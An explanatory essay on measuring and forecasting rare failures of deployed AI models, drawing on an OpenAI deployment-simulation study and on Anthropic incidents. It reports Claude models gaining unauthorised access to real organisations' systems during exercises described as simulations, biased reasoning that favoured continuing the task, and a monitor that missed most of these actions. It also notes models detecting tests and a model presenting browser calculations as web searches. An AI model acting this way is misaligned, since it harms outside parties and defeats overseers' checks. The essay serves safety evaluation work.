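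The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of some prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, predicted it in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. They did better mainly where rates had changed a lot.

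The worst forecast was for how often the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. With an exact copy of that software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed how they generate replies to match real use more closely.

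Realistic conversations also make tests harder for a model to detect. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more for each group of conventional tests.

The method cannot measure failures below a certain rate, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about one in 200,000 messages in these experiments. The table shows how many failures a service with a billion queries a day would have at that rate and at lower rates.

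| Failure rate | Failures at a billion queries a day | Chance that a million simulated replies contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 a day | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 a day | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 a day | 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 every 2.7 years | over 99.99% |

The lowest rate that can be ruled out is higher for failures that nobody has described in advance. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed only that their search would notice a kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the result excludes only kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three would put the limit at one in 233,000, but it applies only if the search would notice even a single case.

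They suggest extending the method to rarer failures through a form of importance sampling. This would not help if a failure arises only from a new ability that no old conversation calls on.

### Tests that were real

Deployment simulation tries to make a test look like real use. In incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, a real environment was instead presented as a simulation. During four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models received instructions that described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

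The measured rate of this failure depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, a rate of roughly one run in 24,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found seven such runs in all, or one in 69 million. The failure seems to have been rare mainly because the situation that led to it was rare, so neither rate is much help in predicting what the models would do if it arose again. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate would probably have been lower in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions.

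The false description of the situation was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. Giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

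Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release. The tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so running them more often would not have helped. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models, but these did not show how serious the problems could become.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of the simulated runs. They were also much less prone to the biased reasoning, although Anthropic had not been tracking that reasoning closely before investigating the incidents. Anthropic regards this as good behaviour generalising from training with other aims. If so, data about other situations reduced, but did not eliminate, a failure that developers had not yet identified.

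### Learning after the first failure

Anthropic could respond to these incidents by notifying the organisations affected, adding tests for the same situation and tightening its rules for outside testing partners. When a developer can respond to incidents in this way, a system may not need to be ultra-reliable from the start.

For example, suppose a service with a billion queries a day has 100 unrelated kinds of failure, each affecting one query in a billion. Each kind first occurs after about a day on average. If the developer notices it at once and takes a week to repair it, that kind causes about eight failures, and all 100 kinds together cause about 800. Without repairs, they would cause 36,500 in the first year. The developer does not have to show before release that each kind is rarer than one in a billion, and the failures supply the examples for training. Whether 800 failures are acceptable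 depends on the harm each one does, since the developer can easily reverse a wrong refund but cannot reverse a death, even if it can prevent the next one.

The record of use provides much less evidence about a catastrophe that would leave no chance to repair anything. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the chance of such an event in the coming year is at most 1%. By the rule of three, this would take about 300 years of use without one. More traffic would not shorten the wait, because it would increase the exposure in the coming year by the same proportion. The developer must rely on tests outside normal use, on less serious incidents that may give warning, and on designs that limit the damage from a single failure. For instance, a system might ask a person for help before taking an unfamiliar and irreversible action.

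Littlewood and Strigini also mention the option of setting less strict requirements early in a system's life and tightening them as experience accumulates. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

### Gaps in the record

The figure of 800 failures in that example holds only if the developer notices every failure immediately. Suppose users report only one failure in 100. A kind of failure that occurs once a day would then go unreported for about 100 days on average. Three days without a report would rule out only failure rates above one in ten million, rather than all rates above one in a billion.

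A developer can miss failures even when it searches its own records. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August. Anthropic also tested whether an automated monitor would have caught the incidents. For Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's stated reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The model and its monitor could make the same mistake on the same case, as with the separately written programs.

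For privacy and technical reasons, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT also left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. If harmful requests are more common in the excluded conversations, the measured rates are too low for the service as a whole.

Developers also replace models before a long record of their behavior accumulates. The four models in OpenAI's study came out within about seven months. The rate of hateful content fell from 38 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 to 18 with GPT-5.2, then rose to 39 with GPT-5.4, so a low rate in one model did not guarantee a low rate in the next.

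Users' behaviour changes too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. They recommend forecasting from the most recent conversations, but warn that their results do not show how accurate the forecasts would be after a large jump in what a model can do. Attackers can also change their behaviour deliberately. A request that one user in a billion sends today may quickly become common if someone publishes it.
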